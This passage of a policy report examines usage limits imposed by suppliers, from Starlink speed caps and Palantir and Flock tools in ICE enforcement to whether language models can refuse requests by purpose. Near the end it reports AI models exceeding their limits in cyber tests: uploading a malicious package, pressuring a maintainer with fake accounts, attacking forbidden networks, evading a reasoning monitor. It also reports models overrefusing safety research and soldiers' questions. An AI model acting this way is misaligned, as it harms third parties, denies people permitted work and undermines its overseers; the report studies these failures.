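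This is the most successful use of gating in the case. Musk said on 1 February that the steps had probably worked, and Militarnyi described Starlink in October as blocked for Russians in the occupied territories. Neither said how many drones were stopped. The burden on legitimate users was real but limited, since owners had to register and anyone without an exemption lost service when moving at high speed. Euromaidan Press' *Can Starlink block Russian drones?* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 30,000 systems in Ukrainian use, which gives some idea of how many had to be registered.

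The Russians' earlier use of front men shows the weakness of relying on identity. A registry can establish that an account has permission, but not who is holding the terminal. Someone also has to report each registered terminal that the enemy captures. The Ukrainian government had good reason to keep the list accurate, because its own forces were meant to benefit.

### The same limit turned on Ukraine

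On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones with Starshield access began losing their connections. Reports differ on the speed at which this happened. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) says that links first failed above 160 km/h and that the limit fell to 60–80 km/h the next day before rising again. Militarnyi reports failures at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the unit and the vehicle, and says the limit rose to 160 km/h on 15 October. Different user accounts may have had different limits at the same time.

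The lower figures are close to the limit set for ordinary terminals in early 2026, as one would expect if some military exemptions had stopped working. Kirill Lyukov, who heads the drone department at a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army, suspected political pressure from Washington but did not rule out a software fault. If the change was deliberate, it required no new tool, because the exemptions that protected Ukraine's drones from the anti-Russian limit had also made it possible to slow them down by changing a setting.

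There is considerable evidence of a deliberate order, but no agreement on who gave it. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites two US officials and a Western official who said Pentagon leaders had received a message that Starshield needed to be slowed for Ukraine. A senior US official answered that "no such request was ever made by the president", which leaves open whether somebody else in the White House made it. Musk said that the US military or the president decides on any limits to Starshield. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had "nothing to do" with Starlink's decisions.

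The order came while President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. If it was meant to prevent those attacks, it applied in the wrong place, because the refineries are in Russia, where Starlink has never been available to Ukrainian forces. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* reports that Kyiv had asked for American approval, and more than $1 billion, to change that. The cap instead disrupted strikes in occupied territory and air defence over Ukraine, which could still have put pressure on Kyiv to stop the refinery attacks.

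On 24 October Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) announced that connections were stable again above 400 km/h. The same day, Musk wrote that SpaceX had, the week before, closed a "loophole" that let Ukraine use commercial Starlink for offensive strikes. Both statements can be true if SpaceX restricted commercial accounts while the Starshield accounts recovered, but the ministry did not distinguish between the two services.

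Kyiv said the recovery was brief. On 12 November President Volodymyr Zelensky said that a 161 km/h limit again applied along the whole front and in the occupied areas (Reuters, *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*, 2026). A SpaceX official denied this in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (Altman, 2026): "This is false. There has been no change." Zelensky said the company had instead told him there was "some kind of technical issue", which he did not believe. Two soldiers told Cook in mid-November that the limits were still in place. The dispute remained open on 2 December, when *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that NATO could not tell who was responsible either.

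### Why speed is a poor test of purpose

A speed limit works when the forbidden use is faster than the permitted ones. This was mostly true in early 2026, because Russian attack drones flew fast and most unregistered terminals stood still or travelled by road. The list of exempt accounts allowed Ukraine's own drones to exceed the limit.

The speed cap works much less well for the distinction Musk draws between offensive and defensive use. An interceptor has to fly at least as fast as the drone it is chasing, and Russia increasingly sends jet-powered drones. Ukraine's prime minister expected up to 6,500 of them in November, 12 times as many as in August. According to Zelensky, interceptors lost contact with their operators above 100 miles per hour (161 km/h) and could not catch the jet-powered drones, so more of those drones reached electrical substations. A slower attack drone could still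 strike a depot under the same cap. James Westlake, who works for the Ukrainian intelligence firm Molfar, told Cook that the limits had mainly damaged Ukraine's ability to protect civilians, not its ability to fight.

SpaceX could try adding location to the test. It might allow high speeds over Ukrainian-held cities, where interceptors work, and cap them over occupied land, where many strikes take place. But Ukraine also wants to intercept drones before they reach its cities, and its own attack drones start their flights on the Ukrainian side. Each extra rule would block some strikes but also hinder some defence, and pilots would adapt their routes and drones to the limits.

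Suppliers of language models have even less to work with, because a translation has no speed.

### Who should control the switch?

Musk wrote in October that without Starlink "the Ukrainian front line would collapse immediately". He insisted this was a statement of fact, not a threat. The objection to private control is that if one company can decide where an army's communications work, its owner can influence the outcome of a battle without being accountable to the soldiers or to voters in either country. According to Reuters, Musk used this power in Kherson. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might gain a similar veto over American operations, although Anthropic had no way to switch Claude off.

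SpaceX can reply that it offered an internet service and never agreed to become part of a weapon. Shotwell made this point in 2023 when she said that a company selling connectivity in a conflict wants "to be careful of how they use it". A supplier with no right to refuse a use would have to support attacks it considers reckless, and might decide not to help at all next time. This is a good argument for stating limits before an army depends on the service, but a much weaker one for imposing them once soldiers have planned an operation around a connection that has worked for months.

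The events of October suggest that handing the decision to a government, as Starshield was supposed to do, is not enough. Voters can hold a government responsible only if they can find out who made the decision. American officials and SpaceX each attributed the October decision to the other, and Ukrainian officials say they received no warning. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, but he declined and called the disruption a contractual matter for the Air Force and the Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026).

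The measures against Russian drones were easier to justify because Ukraine's government had asked for them, announced the whitelist in advance and arranged exemptions for its own forces. A contract could require similar steps for any later change, such as notice to the user and approval from a named official. The operator would still be able to impose a sudden cap, but doing so would clearly breach the contract. Ukraine has little leverage to demand such terms. It is developing its own satellite network, but Altman reports that even Ukrainian officials do not expect it to come close to replacing SpaceX's.

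## Case files and number-plate cameras in US immigration enforcement

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people from inside the United States, relies partly on technology that two companies first supplied for other work. Palantir, which also supplies the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built ICE's case-management software for criminal investigators. Flock Safety sells number-plate cameras to local police, who can search one another's data and have done so for ICE. SpaceX could at least slow down a fast-moving Starlink terminal, but case files and number plates don't show whether an officer is pursuing a smuggler or planning a deportation.

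### What ICE bought in 2014

ICE has two main branches. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) investigates cross-border crimes such as drug smuggling and child exploitation. Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO) arrests, detains and deports immigrants, mostly under civil law.

In a statement of objectives from May 2014, ICE (2014) described a system called Investigative Case Management (ICM), which was meant to help Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) "investigate, manage, and report" on its work. ICM would link people, vehicles and businesses to case files, search other government databases and record agents' working hours. Palantir's contract was worth $41.6 million, according to the award notice (ICE, 2014). *Palantir Provides the Engine for Donald Trump's Deportation Machine* (The Intercept, 2017) reports that hundreds of pages of funding documents from 2014 do not mention Enforcement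 and Removal Operations (ERO).

Two years later, ERO was among ICM's users, according to the *Privacy Impact Assessment for ICE Investigative Case Management* (2016) from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department. ERO managed its criminal immigration cases in ICM. It kept its civil cases in a separate database, but its officers also searched ICM for information that could help with those cases. Some ICE lawyers could read ICM records when arguing for deportations in court.

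ICE had described the system as a tool for HSI, so this was scope drift, but there is no evidence of a breach. No published term reserved the software for HSI, and the contracts were hard to obtain. Amnesty International's *Failing to Do Right* (2020) reports that the organisation had asked Palantir for copies and filed freedom-of-information requests. The change came before Donald Trump took office, and DHS disclosed it in a public document.

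### "We do not work for E.R.O."

Palantir nevertheless told The New York Times that it worked only for HSI. "We do not work for E.R.O.," a spokesperson said. The Intercept's *Peter Thiel’s Palantir Was Used to Bust Relatives of Migrant Children* (2019) compared this statement with an ICE plan from May 2017 for an operation against relatives of children who had crossed the border alone.

HSI and ERO ran the operation together in mixed teams of special agents and deportation officers. The plan recommended that agents record each encounter with a child in ICM. If they learned enough about a parent or another relative, they would send a new case through ICM to the team for the relevant area. That team would question the relatives, seek criminal charges where it could, and arrest anyone it met without legal status.

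ICE told The Intercept that the operation led to 443 arrests, of which 35 were criminal, so more than nine in ten were civil immigration arrests. The Intercept concluded that Palantir's claim was false. The instructions it quoted show that ICM cases guided teams that included deportation officers. They don't show whether those officers opened the software themselves or got the information from HSI colleagues.

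In a letter to Amnesty International, Palantir (2020) maintained that its software "is not used by ERO" and called privacy assessments suggesting otherwise "simply wrong and misleading". It said it was working with ICE's privacy office to correct them.

The supplier and the customer contradicted each other about who was using the product. DHS was better placed to know, because ICE controlled the accounts, and its assessment distinguishes carefully between ERO's criminal and civil work. However, DHS wrote the assessment while ICE was still introducing the system, and parts of it describe future use. A list of ICM users would have settled the question, but neither side published one.

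The letter also showed that the software would have been used in immigration enforcement even if only HSI had used it. Palantir acknowledged that HSI sometimes used ICM to organise workplace enforcement. In 2018 HSI made 1,525 civil arrests of undocumented workers in such operations, about 3.5 percent of its 44,069 arrests. Palantir stressed that this share was small, and said it had declined contracts with ERO because of possible human rights violations. Mijente, an immigrant-rights organisation, replied that by enabling arrests in workplace raids, the software "funnels people into immigrant detention", whichever branch makes the arrest.

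In June 2022, Palantir (2022) still called the distinction between the branches "considerably clearer" than its critics believed, and pointed to the branches' separate staff and information systems.

### Why a boundary inside one agency is weak

Palantir limited which branch of ICE it signed contracts with, but ICE decided who received an account. A company that refuses to sell to ERO has little control over who uses its software once HSI owns it and shares it with colleagues. Both branches answer to the same leadership, which can put their officers on one team, as it did in 2017.

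ICM made it easy to share records. By default, every user could see every other user's records, so that two investigators would not unknowingly interfere with each other's cases. Investigators could restrict access to sensitive cases. The system also exported its records every 24 hours to FALCON, another Palantir product that ICE used for analysis. The Intercept (2017) reported that ICE had repeatedly declined to say when ERO agents could use FALCON. In response to a freedom-of-information request, ICE said it had found no internal rules on FALCON's use, though its search may have been incomplete.

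A branch's work can also change. Palantir conceded in its letter that the Trump administration had directed HSI to expand its civil enforcement. HSI agents could then use ICM for more immigration arrests even if no ERO officer had access. OpenAI's exclusion of the NSA has a similar weakness, because another part of the Pentagon could run a task for the NSA.

ICE could have drawn a firmer boundary by keeping ERO's accounts on a separate system and blocking exports from ICM. Palantir could have asked for a contract term requiring its consent before ICE added a new group of users, which would at least have given the company something to enforce when it read the 2016 assessment. Instead, it spent years asking ICE to change the assessment's wording.

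ICM logged every user's actions and alerted investigators when someone else opened their records. These features could help catch an agent who looked up a neighbour out of curiosity. But DHS had allowed ERO to search the system for its civil cases, so a deportation officer's search would have appeared in the log as normal use.

### ImmigrationOS and the end of the distinction

Palantir gave up the distinction in spring 2025. An internal wiki page, which 404 Media obtained and published in full in *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*, describes how this happened. HSI's leaders asked Palantir for help with work across the whole agency. In three weeks the company built a prototype that showed immigration agents the location and criminal history of people with final deportation orders. ICE then updated the ICM contract to pay for more work.

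On the page, Palantir told its staff that supporting ICE's immigration mission meant moving into ERO and into work "substantially distinct from our historical scope". Suppliers rarely say so clearly that their work has expanded beyond its original scope. The statement also suggests that Palantir really did see its earlier work as separate from ERO's, even if DHS did not.

The new system is called ImmigrationOS. *Palantir's partnership with ICE deepens* (Axios, 2025) gives a price of $30 million and a prototype deadline of 25 September 2025. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the system was meant to help ICE find people it had prioritised for removal, track those who left voluntarily, and organise deportations more efficiently.

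Adding this work to its existing contract for ICM support let ICE move quickly, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*. HigherGov reports that the contract's potential value has risen from $95.9 million to $159.4 million since ICE first awarded it, an increase of about twice the price of ImmigrationOS. ICE thus used an agreement for investigators' case files to buy deportation software, without a new competition in which someone might have questioned the change of purpose.

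The change was an amendment that Palantir could have refused. In 2020 it cited human rights as its reason for turning down ERO. In 2025 it cited national security and growing public support, in both parties, for enforcing immigration law. It also argued that better data would make enforcement more accurate and help protect due process. That argument is reasonable, since an outdated address can send armed officers to the wrong family, but accurate data also makes it easier to deport more people. Palantir conceded that many risks "will not be within our means to address".

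### Palantir's work for ICE in 2026

By January 2026 Palantir was working on an app called ELITE. It shows potential deportation targets on a map, provides a dossier on each person and scores how likely their address is to be current. ICE uses it to find places where many people it could detain may live, according to 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*.

Five ICE officials said that ELITE comes installed on every deportation officer's phone, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026). One officer said that recruits could open the app before they had passed their full background checks. DHS never published a privacy assessment for ELITE, although the law required one. The public had learned from such an assessment that ERO had access to ICM. Neither DHS nor Palantir answered Loftus's request for comment.

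ICE keeps adding data and functions to its Palantir platforms. In August it planned to pay LexisNexis, a data broker, millions of dollars for information to feed into one of them, partly for ERO's use (Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*). In October it cancelled a competition for the system that tracks visa screening and decided to move the records onto Palantir's Foundry platform. Tang (2026), in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition*, notes that ICE gave no cost, schedule or reason for choosing Palantir. Tang still considers the move technically sensible, because HSI had spent more than $150 million on its own analysis platform and many agents had stopped using it.

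Tang also mentions court filings alleging that ICE used the Palantir-built case system to compile dossiers on people who observed its operations. If the filings are right, the system's use has widened again, beyond people ICE might deport.

In November 2026 Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, agreed with President Trump that the immigration crackdown had gone too far. "I'm glad he's saying in public now what I've been saying in private," he told Politico, as quoted in Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026). Raw Story's account includes no new limits on how ICE may use Palantir's software.

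### How local cameras became a national search tool

A Flock camera photographs passing cars and records each one's number plate, make and model. Police can then search for a plate to find out where a car has been. According to 404 Media, an agency that shares its own data can join a national lookup tool and search cameras in other states. A town that joins to trace stolen cars therefore also lets officers who work under different laws and priorities search its cameras.

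Stanley (2025), in *I’m Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock*, for the American Civil Liberties Union, writes that it emerged in May 2025 that local officers were running national searches for ICE for immigration purposes, so ICE could benefit without an account. The officers were permitted to use the tool, and the tool itself was permitted, but they passed the results to an agency with a different purpose. This was downstream use in states with no rule against it, but the same search could break the law in states that restrict such sharing.

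Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another federal agency, had direct access to the Flock network and could search more than 80,000 cameras. It ran at least 118 searches between 13 May and 13 June 2025, according to 404 Media's findings in Capitol Fax (2025). The search count comes from data that police in Boulder, Colorado, released to the creator of a map of Flock cameras. It covers all of CBP's known searches in that period, whatever their purpose.

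### The Illinois audit

A 2023 Illinois law bars police from sharing plate-reader data with agencies investigating undocumented immigrants or out-of-state abortions, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias ordered an audit in June 2025 after reports that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had ended a pregnancy.

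Giannoulias's office sampled 12 local police agencies and found that Flock lacked proper safeguards for sharing data and that CBP had been able to search Illinois cameras through a pilot programme. Flock's leadership had been unaware of the pilot, according to the office's statement in Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. Capitol News Illinois reported that hundreds of police agencies outside Illinois also had access to the state's data.

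Giannoulias announced in August that Flock had broken state law, but he did not say that CBP had been looking for immigrants (MCAC's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies*). Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said the company had not identified any searches focused on immigration. The auditors could find out who had access much more easily than why each person searched. Microsoft's investigators likewise had an easier task looking for an archive of calls than they would have had tracing its use in airstrikes.

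### What Flock changed

Flock paused its pilots with CBP and HSI across the country. Langley admitted that the company had communicated poorly and had not created separate permissions for federal users. Particle News lists the changes that followed. Flock now labels federal inquiries and requires federal agencies to make one-to-one requests instead of searching the whole network at once. It also blocked searches whose stated reason included certain words, such as "abortion", and removed some states from the national lookup tool.

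Flock Safety had already begun an internal audit in May, and by the time it responded to Illinois, it had cut off 47 agencies from the state's data. Despite promising to comply with Illinois law, each had made several searches for reasons the law does not allow. Flock could see the stated reasons and act on them, which Anthropic could not do with the Pentagon's prompts. But Flock's test for removal did not cover agencies that had made only one forbidden search or whose officers had entered an acceptable but false reason.

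Restricting federal accounts is probably the strongest of these measures because it does not depend on anyone's honesty, but it does not stop a local officer from searching on ICE's behalf. More than 2,300 police departments assist the agency, and their help can include sharing Flock data, according to *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026). Many of them can share it legally.

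### What a stated reason can reveal

An audit log of plate searches can record who searched, when, for which plate and for what reason. It works well for catching people who see no need to hide what they are doing. Flock found the 47 agencies because their officers had written down reasons that Illinois forbids. Logs can also reveal patterns, such as an officer searching for the same car every evening. If each entry includes a case number, an auditor can check whether the case exists and relates to the car.

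But nobody can tell from the log whether the reason is true. An officer who is helping ICE can write "stolen vehicle", or just "investigation", and the entry will look like thousands of others. The log also covers only the search, so it has no record of a later phone call in which the officer gives ICE the car's location.

Word filters may even make the logs less useful. An officer whose search is blocked because of the word "immigration" learns to give a different reason, and the auditor loses the honest entry that would have exposed the search. If the logs also recorded blocked attempts, an auditor could see that the officer searched for the same plate a minute later with a different reason.

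Misuse seems to have remained a serious problem. *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026) reports that by August 2026 The Washington Post had counted more than 50 cases in which officers used plate-reader databases for unauthorised purposes, often to follow wives, girlfriends or former partners. In San Jose, California, police officials said an officer had looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she was. The department fired the officer, but prosecutors did not charge him, partly because California's law on unauthorised searches does not cover plate data.

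The officers in these cases had personal motives, so the cases do not show that Flock's immigration controls failed. The true number of such cases is probably higher, because the count omits officers who entered a believable reason and aroused no suspicion. There is no comparable public count of immigration searches since Flock made its changes, so it is unclear whether those searches have become rarer or only harder to recognise.

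Police can also use the cameras without running a search. The cameras compare each passing plate with "hotlists" of cars that police are looking for, and alert officers to a match. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has warned that police may be scanning for immigrants this way, in *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (Maass, 2026). No officer has to type a reason when a car passes, so an auditor would have to examine who put the plate on the list and why.

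### Tighter rules in 2026

Flock introduced further auditing and accountability controls in August 2026, in response to concern about surveillance and police misuse (Duffy 2026, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*). Springfield, the capital of Illinois, decided to keep its Flock cameras after the state audit, according to the Illinois Times. Other cities have covered theirs with bin bags, as Tim Cushing reported on Techdirt in June.

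At the end of September, Missouri's governor ordered police to state a "legitimate purpose" for every search, audit searches monthly and delete records within 30 days unless they belong to an active investigation. Audits may not catch an officer who lies convincingly about the purpose of a search, and each agency checks its own officers. Deletion is more dependable because officers can't search deleted records, whatever reason they give. Lawmakers in Wyoming are considering a three-minute limit on keeping records of plates that are of no interest to police. Neither time limit stops officers from acting on a live alert. Agencies should keep search logs for longer than plate records, or evidence of misuse will disappear along with the data.

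In October House Democrats asked ICE how it uses plate-reader data, according to *Congress Presses ICE Over Unchecked ALPR Surveillance* (2026), a report by DeFlock The USA, which campaigns against the cameras. ICE can provide information that local police logs don't contain, including how many arrests began with a search that someone else ran.

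## Whether a model can refuse by purpose

Officers who search Flock's number-plate cameras have to state a reason, though it may be false. A language model often isn't given one. For example, someone might paste in the transcript of an intercepted phone call and ask for a translation. If the speaker is a kidnapper, the translation may help a rescue team find a hostage. If he is a suspected fighter, it may help put him on a target list. The request is worded the same in both cases, so the model has no basis for answering one and declining the other.

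### Content and purpose

A limit on content concerns what a request or an answer contains, such as computer virus code or instructions for making a nerve agent, while a limit on purpose concerns what somebody will do with the answer. Bans on mass surveillance and targeting are mostly limits on purpose, because both activities consist largely of ordinary tasks such as translating, searching and comparing lists.

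Sometimes a request's content reveals its purpose. A request to rank 200 named men by how likely they are to be fighters has few innocent explanations, so a developer could enforce part of a ban on targeting through a rule about content, by training a model to refuse such requests. But the rule would miss an officer who uses the model only to translate calls and ranks the men in another program, and it might stop detectives from ranking suspects in a kidnapping.

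The customer can also describe the purpose to the model. Many systems place standing instructions before every request, and these could say that the users are a disaster-relief team. If the customer is honest, the model can then decline tasks that do not fit, but it cannot check the description. When Microsoft gave the Israeli government special access for hostage rescue in 2023, Microsoft staff considered each request and refused some. Human reviewers can ask the customer questions, but this is impractical for an office that sends thousands of requests a day.

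A model that guesses the purpose of a request from its content can also obstruct legitimate work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to help with the research. Safety researchers must describe dangerous behaviour to study it, and a model may mistake the description for a request.

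### A classifier and 10,000 requests

A supplier can add a classifier to the model, as OpenAI says it has done for the Pentagon. Suppose a ministry sends 10,000 requests to a translation model, and 1 percent of them fall outside the permitted use. The classifier catches 90 percent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

- Forbidden requests: 100 × 0.90 = 90 correct flags, with 10 missed
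- Permitted requests: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495 false flags
- All flags: 90 + 495 = 585, of which 90, or about 15 percent, are correct

Permitted requests outnumber forbidden ones by 99 to 1, so most flags are false even if the classifier wrongly flags only a small share of permitted requests. If the classifier blocks whatever it flags, the ministry loses 495 legitimate translations. If it only reports them, someone has to review 585 requests, and a reviewer who sees the same text as the classifier may be no better at telling what a translation was for.

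The supplier could set the classifier to raise fewer flags. If the classifier then wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of permitted requests and caught 60 percent of forbidden ones, it would raise about 110 flags, 55 percent of them correct. But it would miss 40 forbidden requests instead of 10.

### Counting flags by account

Weak flags become more useful when the supplier counts them for each account. Suppose the 10,000 requests come from 100 accounts that send 100 each, and one intelligence unit sends all the forbidden ones. The classifier flags about 90 of that unit's requests and about five from each of the other accounts. An alarm set at 20 flags would catch the unit. If the classifier's errors are independent of one another, any particular innocent account has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 20.

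This also works when only part of a unit's work is forbidden. An account with 20 forbidden and 80 permitted requests would average 22 flags and usually set off the alarm. The method fails if users spread the forbidden requests across many accounts, since an account with just one would average 5.85 flags, compared with 5 for an account with none.

Errors are also unlikely to be fully independent. A unit that looks for hostages translates threats and talk of weapons all day, so a classifier that reacts to such language might flag that unit as often as it flags a targeting unit.

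Counting flags helps only if forbidden requests differ in some way from permitted ones. In the example, each flag is evidence because the classifier flags forbidden requests 18 times as often as permitted ones. If the text is identical, the classifier has to flag both at the same rate. At 5 percent, it would flag 5 of the 100 forbidden requests and 495 of the 9,900 permitted ones. One percent of its flags would be correct, the same as if it picked requests at random. Every account would average five flags, and more requests would not help distinguish the targeting unit from the rescuers.

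An investigator might still tell them apart using information from outside the text, such as who owns an account or when its traffic suddenly grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes whole operations, some involving surveillance, that the company's threat team disrupted over eight months. Such work requires access to the traffic. With Claude Gov, only the customer or its contractor could count flags, because Anthropic cannot see the monitor's risk scores.

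### How often models refuse military questions

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed measurements of military refusals. It comes from EdgeRunner AI, which develops models for military users and so has an interest in the result. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that a soldier might commonly ask and that an AI model might treat as unsafe. Software searched the answers of 31 public models for phrases such as "I can't", and another model then sorted these answers into refusals, evasions and admissions of ignorance.

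| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.3% | 42.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.9% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

The remaining responses were mostly evasive or blank. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned blank responses 12.8 percent of the time, which the researchers attribute to separate filters that a supplier could easily change for a military customer.

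Because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, these rates do not show how often a soldier would ordinarily meet a refusal. They are more useful for comparing models, since every model received the same questions, supposedly from the same legitimate users. Refusal rates ranged from 26 to 98 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often when it reasoned before answering. Because the purpose was constant, these differences reflect how developers trained and configured their models.

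A high answer rate does not show that a model recognised a legitimate purpose either. FitzGerald and colleagues did not compare soldiers with other people who asked the same questions. A model that answers a soldier's question about how insurgents build a bomb would presumably also answer it for an insurgent.

Refusals were rare in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark that scores how accurately models answer military questions. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine questions, or 1.7 percent, and DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 percent, compared with 25.8 percent of the veterans' questions. The few refusals tended to be on questions with serious consequences, such as when soldiers may attack or how they must treat detainees. A model with a low average refusal rate can therefore still fail to give an officer the rule that protects a detainee.

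Suppliers also build government models that refuse less often. An ordinary model may treat a secret document as a leak, which makes it useless to an analyst whose job is to read such documents. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the improvements included refusing less often to work with classified information. It also said the models had passed the same safety tests as its others, but it gave no refusal rates. The models can run in top-secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

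The supplier of such a model settles the question of purpose before anyone types a request, by deciding that this customer may work with this material and relaxing the limits on content accordingly. That is sensible for document handling, but it makes the model less likely to stop someone inside the agency who uses the same documents for a forbidden purpose. Governments have asked for more. The Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, and a draft US purchasing clause would have prohibited some refusals.

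### Models that misjudged their surroundings

To refuse by purpose, a model has to work out whom its actions will affect and then act on the answer. Claude models failed at both in cybersecurity tests that came to light in 2026. The tests involved no military customer, but investigators could replay them and change what the models knew, which nobody has done publicly with a military deployment.

In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during exercises that involved retrieving hidden data from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open.

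Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software is installed from, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. Separate copies of the model were much more likely to conclude that the system was real when Anthropic showed them single pieces of the same evidence without the history of the task. In replays with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

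What the other models learned affected their behaviour more. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered it because it shared the fictional company's name. It attacked much less often when replays included clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but continued in most replays. Information about purpose can therefore change what a model does, but not reliably.

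The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a similar incident in July. AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, giving them internet access and switching off some safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

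AISI then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026). In Anthropic's replays, the model stopped only 5 percent of the time after researchers added evidence that the developers were real.

Ignorance does not fully explain this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They asked these questions in separate trials, so the model did not necessarily have its answer available when it attacked. A model that can describe a harm correctly may still not take it into account during a long task.

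The model did not reliably obey written limits either. In some runs, AISI's instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of 10 such runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). These runs are the closest parallel to a use limit in a customer's standing instructions, though there were only ten.

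In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain the improvement, but UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. In September, however, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

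In all these exercises, the models were told to attack something, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Military use can differ, since Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's partners allowed offensive cyber operations. Armed forces also run many exercises, so a statement that the target is simulated will sometimes be true.

Filters that checked content did better than the models' judgement. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its general-release models, would have blocked all three incidents that it studied in depth. A classifier can detect malicious code without determining whether the victim is real. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because it relied on Mythos 5's description of the surroundings as simulated. A filter could not enforce a ban on translating for targeting in the same way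 as it blocks cyberattacks, because the translations contain no equivalent of malicious code for it to detect.

### The case for refusals

A model's refusal takes effect before the customer receives an answer and requires no report to the supplier, so the customer can keep its secrets. This matters most where the supplier has no other technical control, as with the Pentagon's copies of Claude. Any refusals that Anthropic trained into those copies still work on a classified network, or on a computer with no network at all.

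Another advantage is that a model refuses within seconds, before anyone has built an operation around the forbidden use. By contrast, Microsoft partially cut off Unit 8200 more than three years after the unit decided to move its recordings to the company's cloud.

Refusals are most useful against people who state openly what they want, and many people do not hide forbidden uses, as Flock found in Illinois. An officer who has never read the contract may ask a model to pick the ten best targets from a list and learn from its refusal that there is a limit. He can still reword the request or split it into harmless-looking parts, but he then knows he is working around a limit.

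The military objects that a model may refuse at the wrong moment, for example when a medic asks about a nerve agent during an attack. That is a good reason to test refusals before deployment and give commanders a list of what the model will not do, so that they can plan around it. Models differed widely on the veterans' questions, which suggests that commanders cannot predict refusals without such tests.

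### Llama and the limits of a licence

Refusals are especially important for downloadable models, because the developer can't disable a user's account or read logs. Meta lets people download its Llama models if they accept a licence. Starting with Llama 2 in 2023, the licence included an acceptable use policy that prohibited use for military purposes, warfare or espionage.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used a Llama 2 model to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They described it in a paper that June as a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and violated its policy. The paper does not show that the army put the chatbot into service, but building it for military use already violated the policy.

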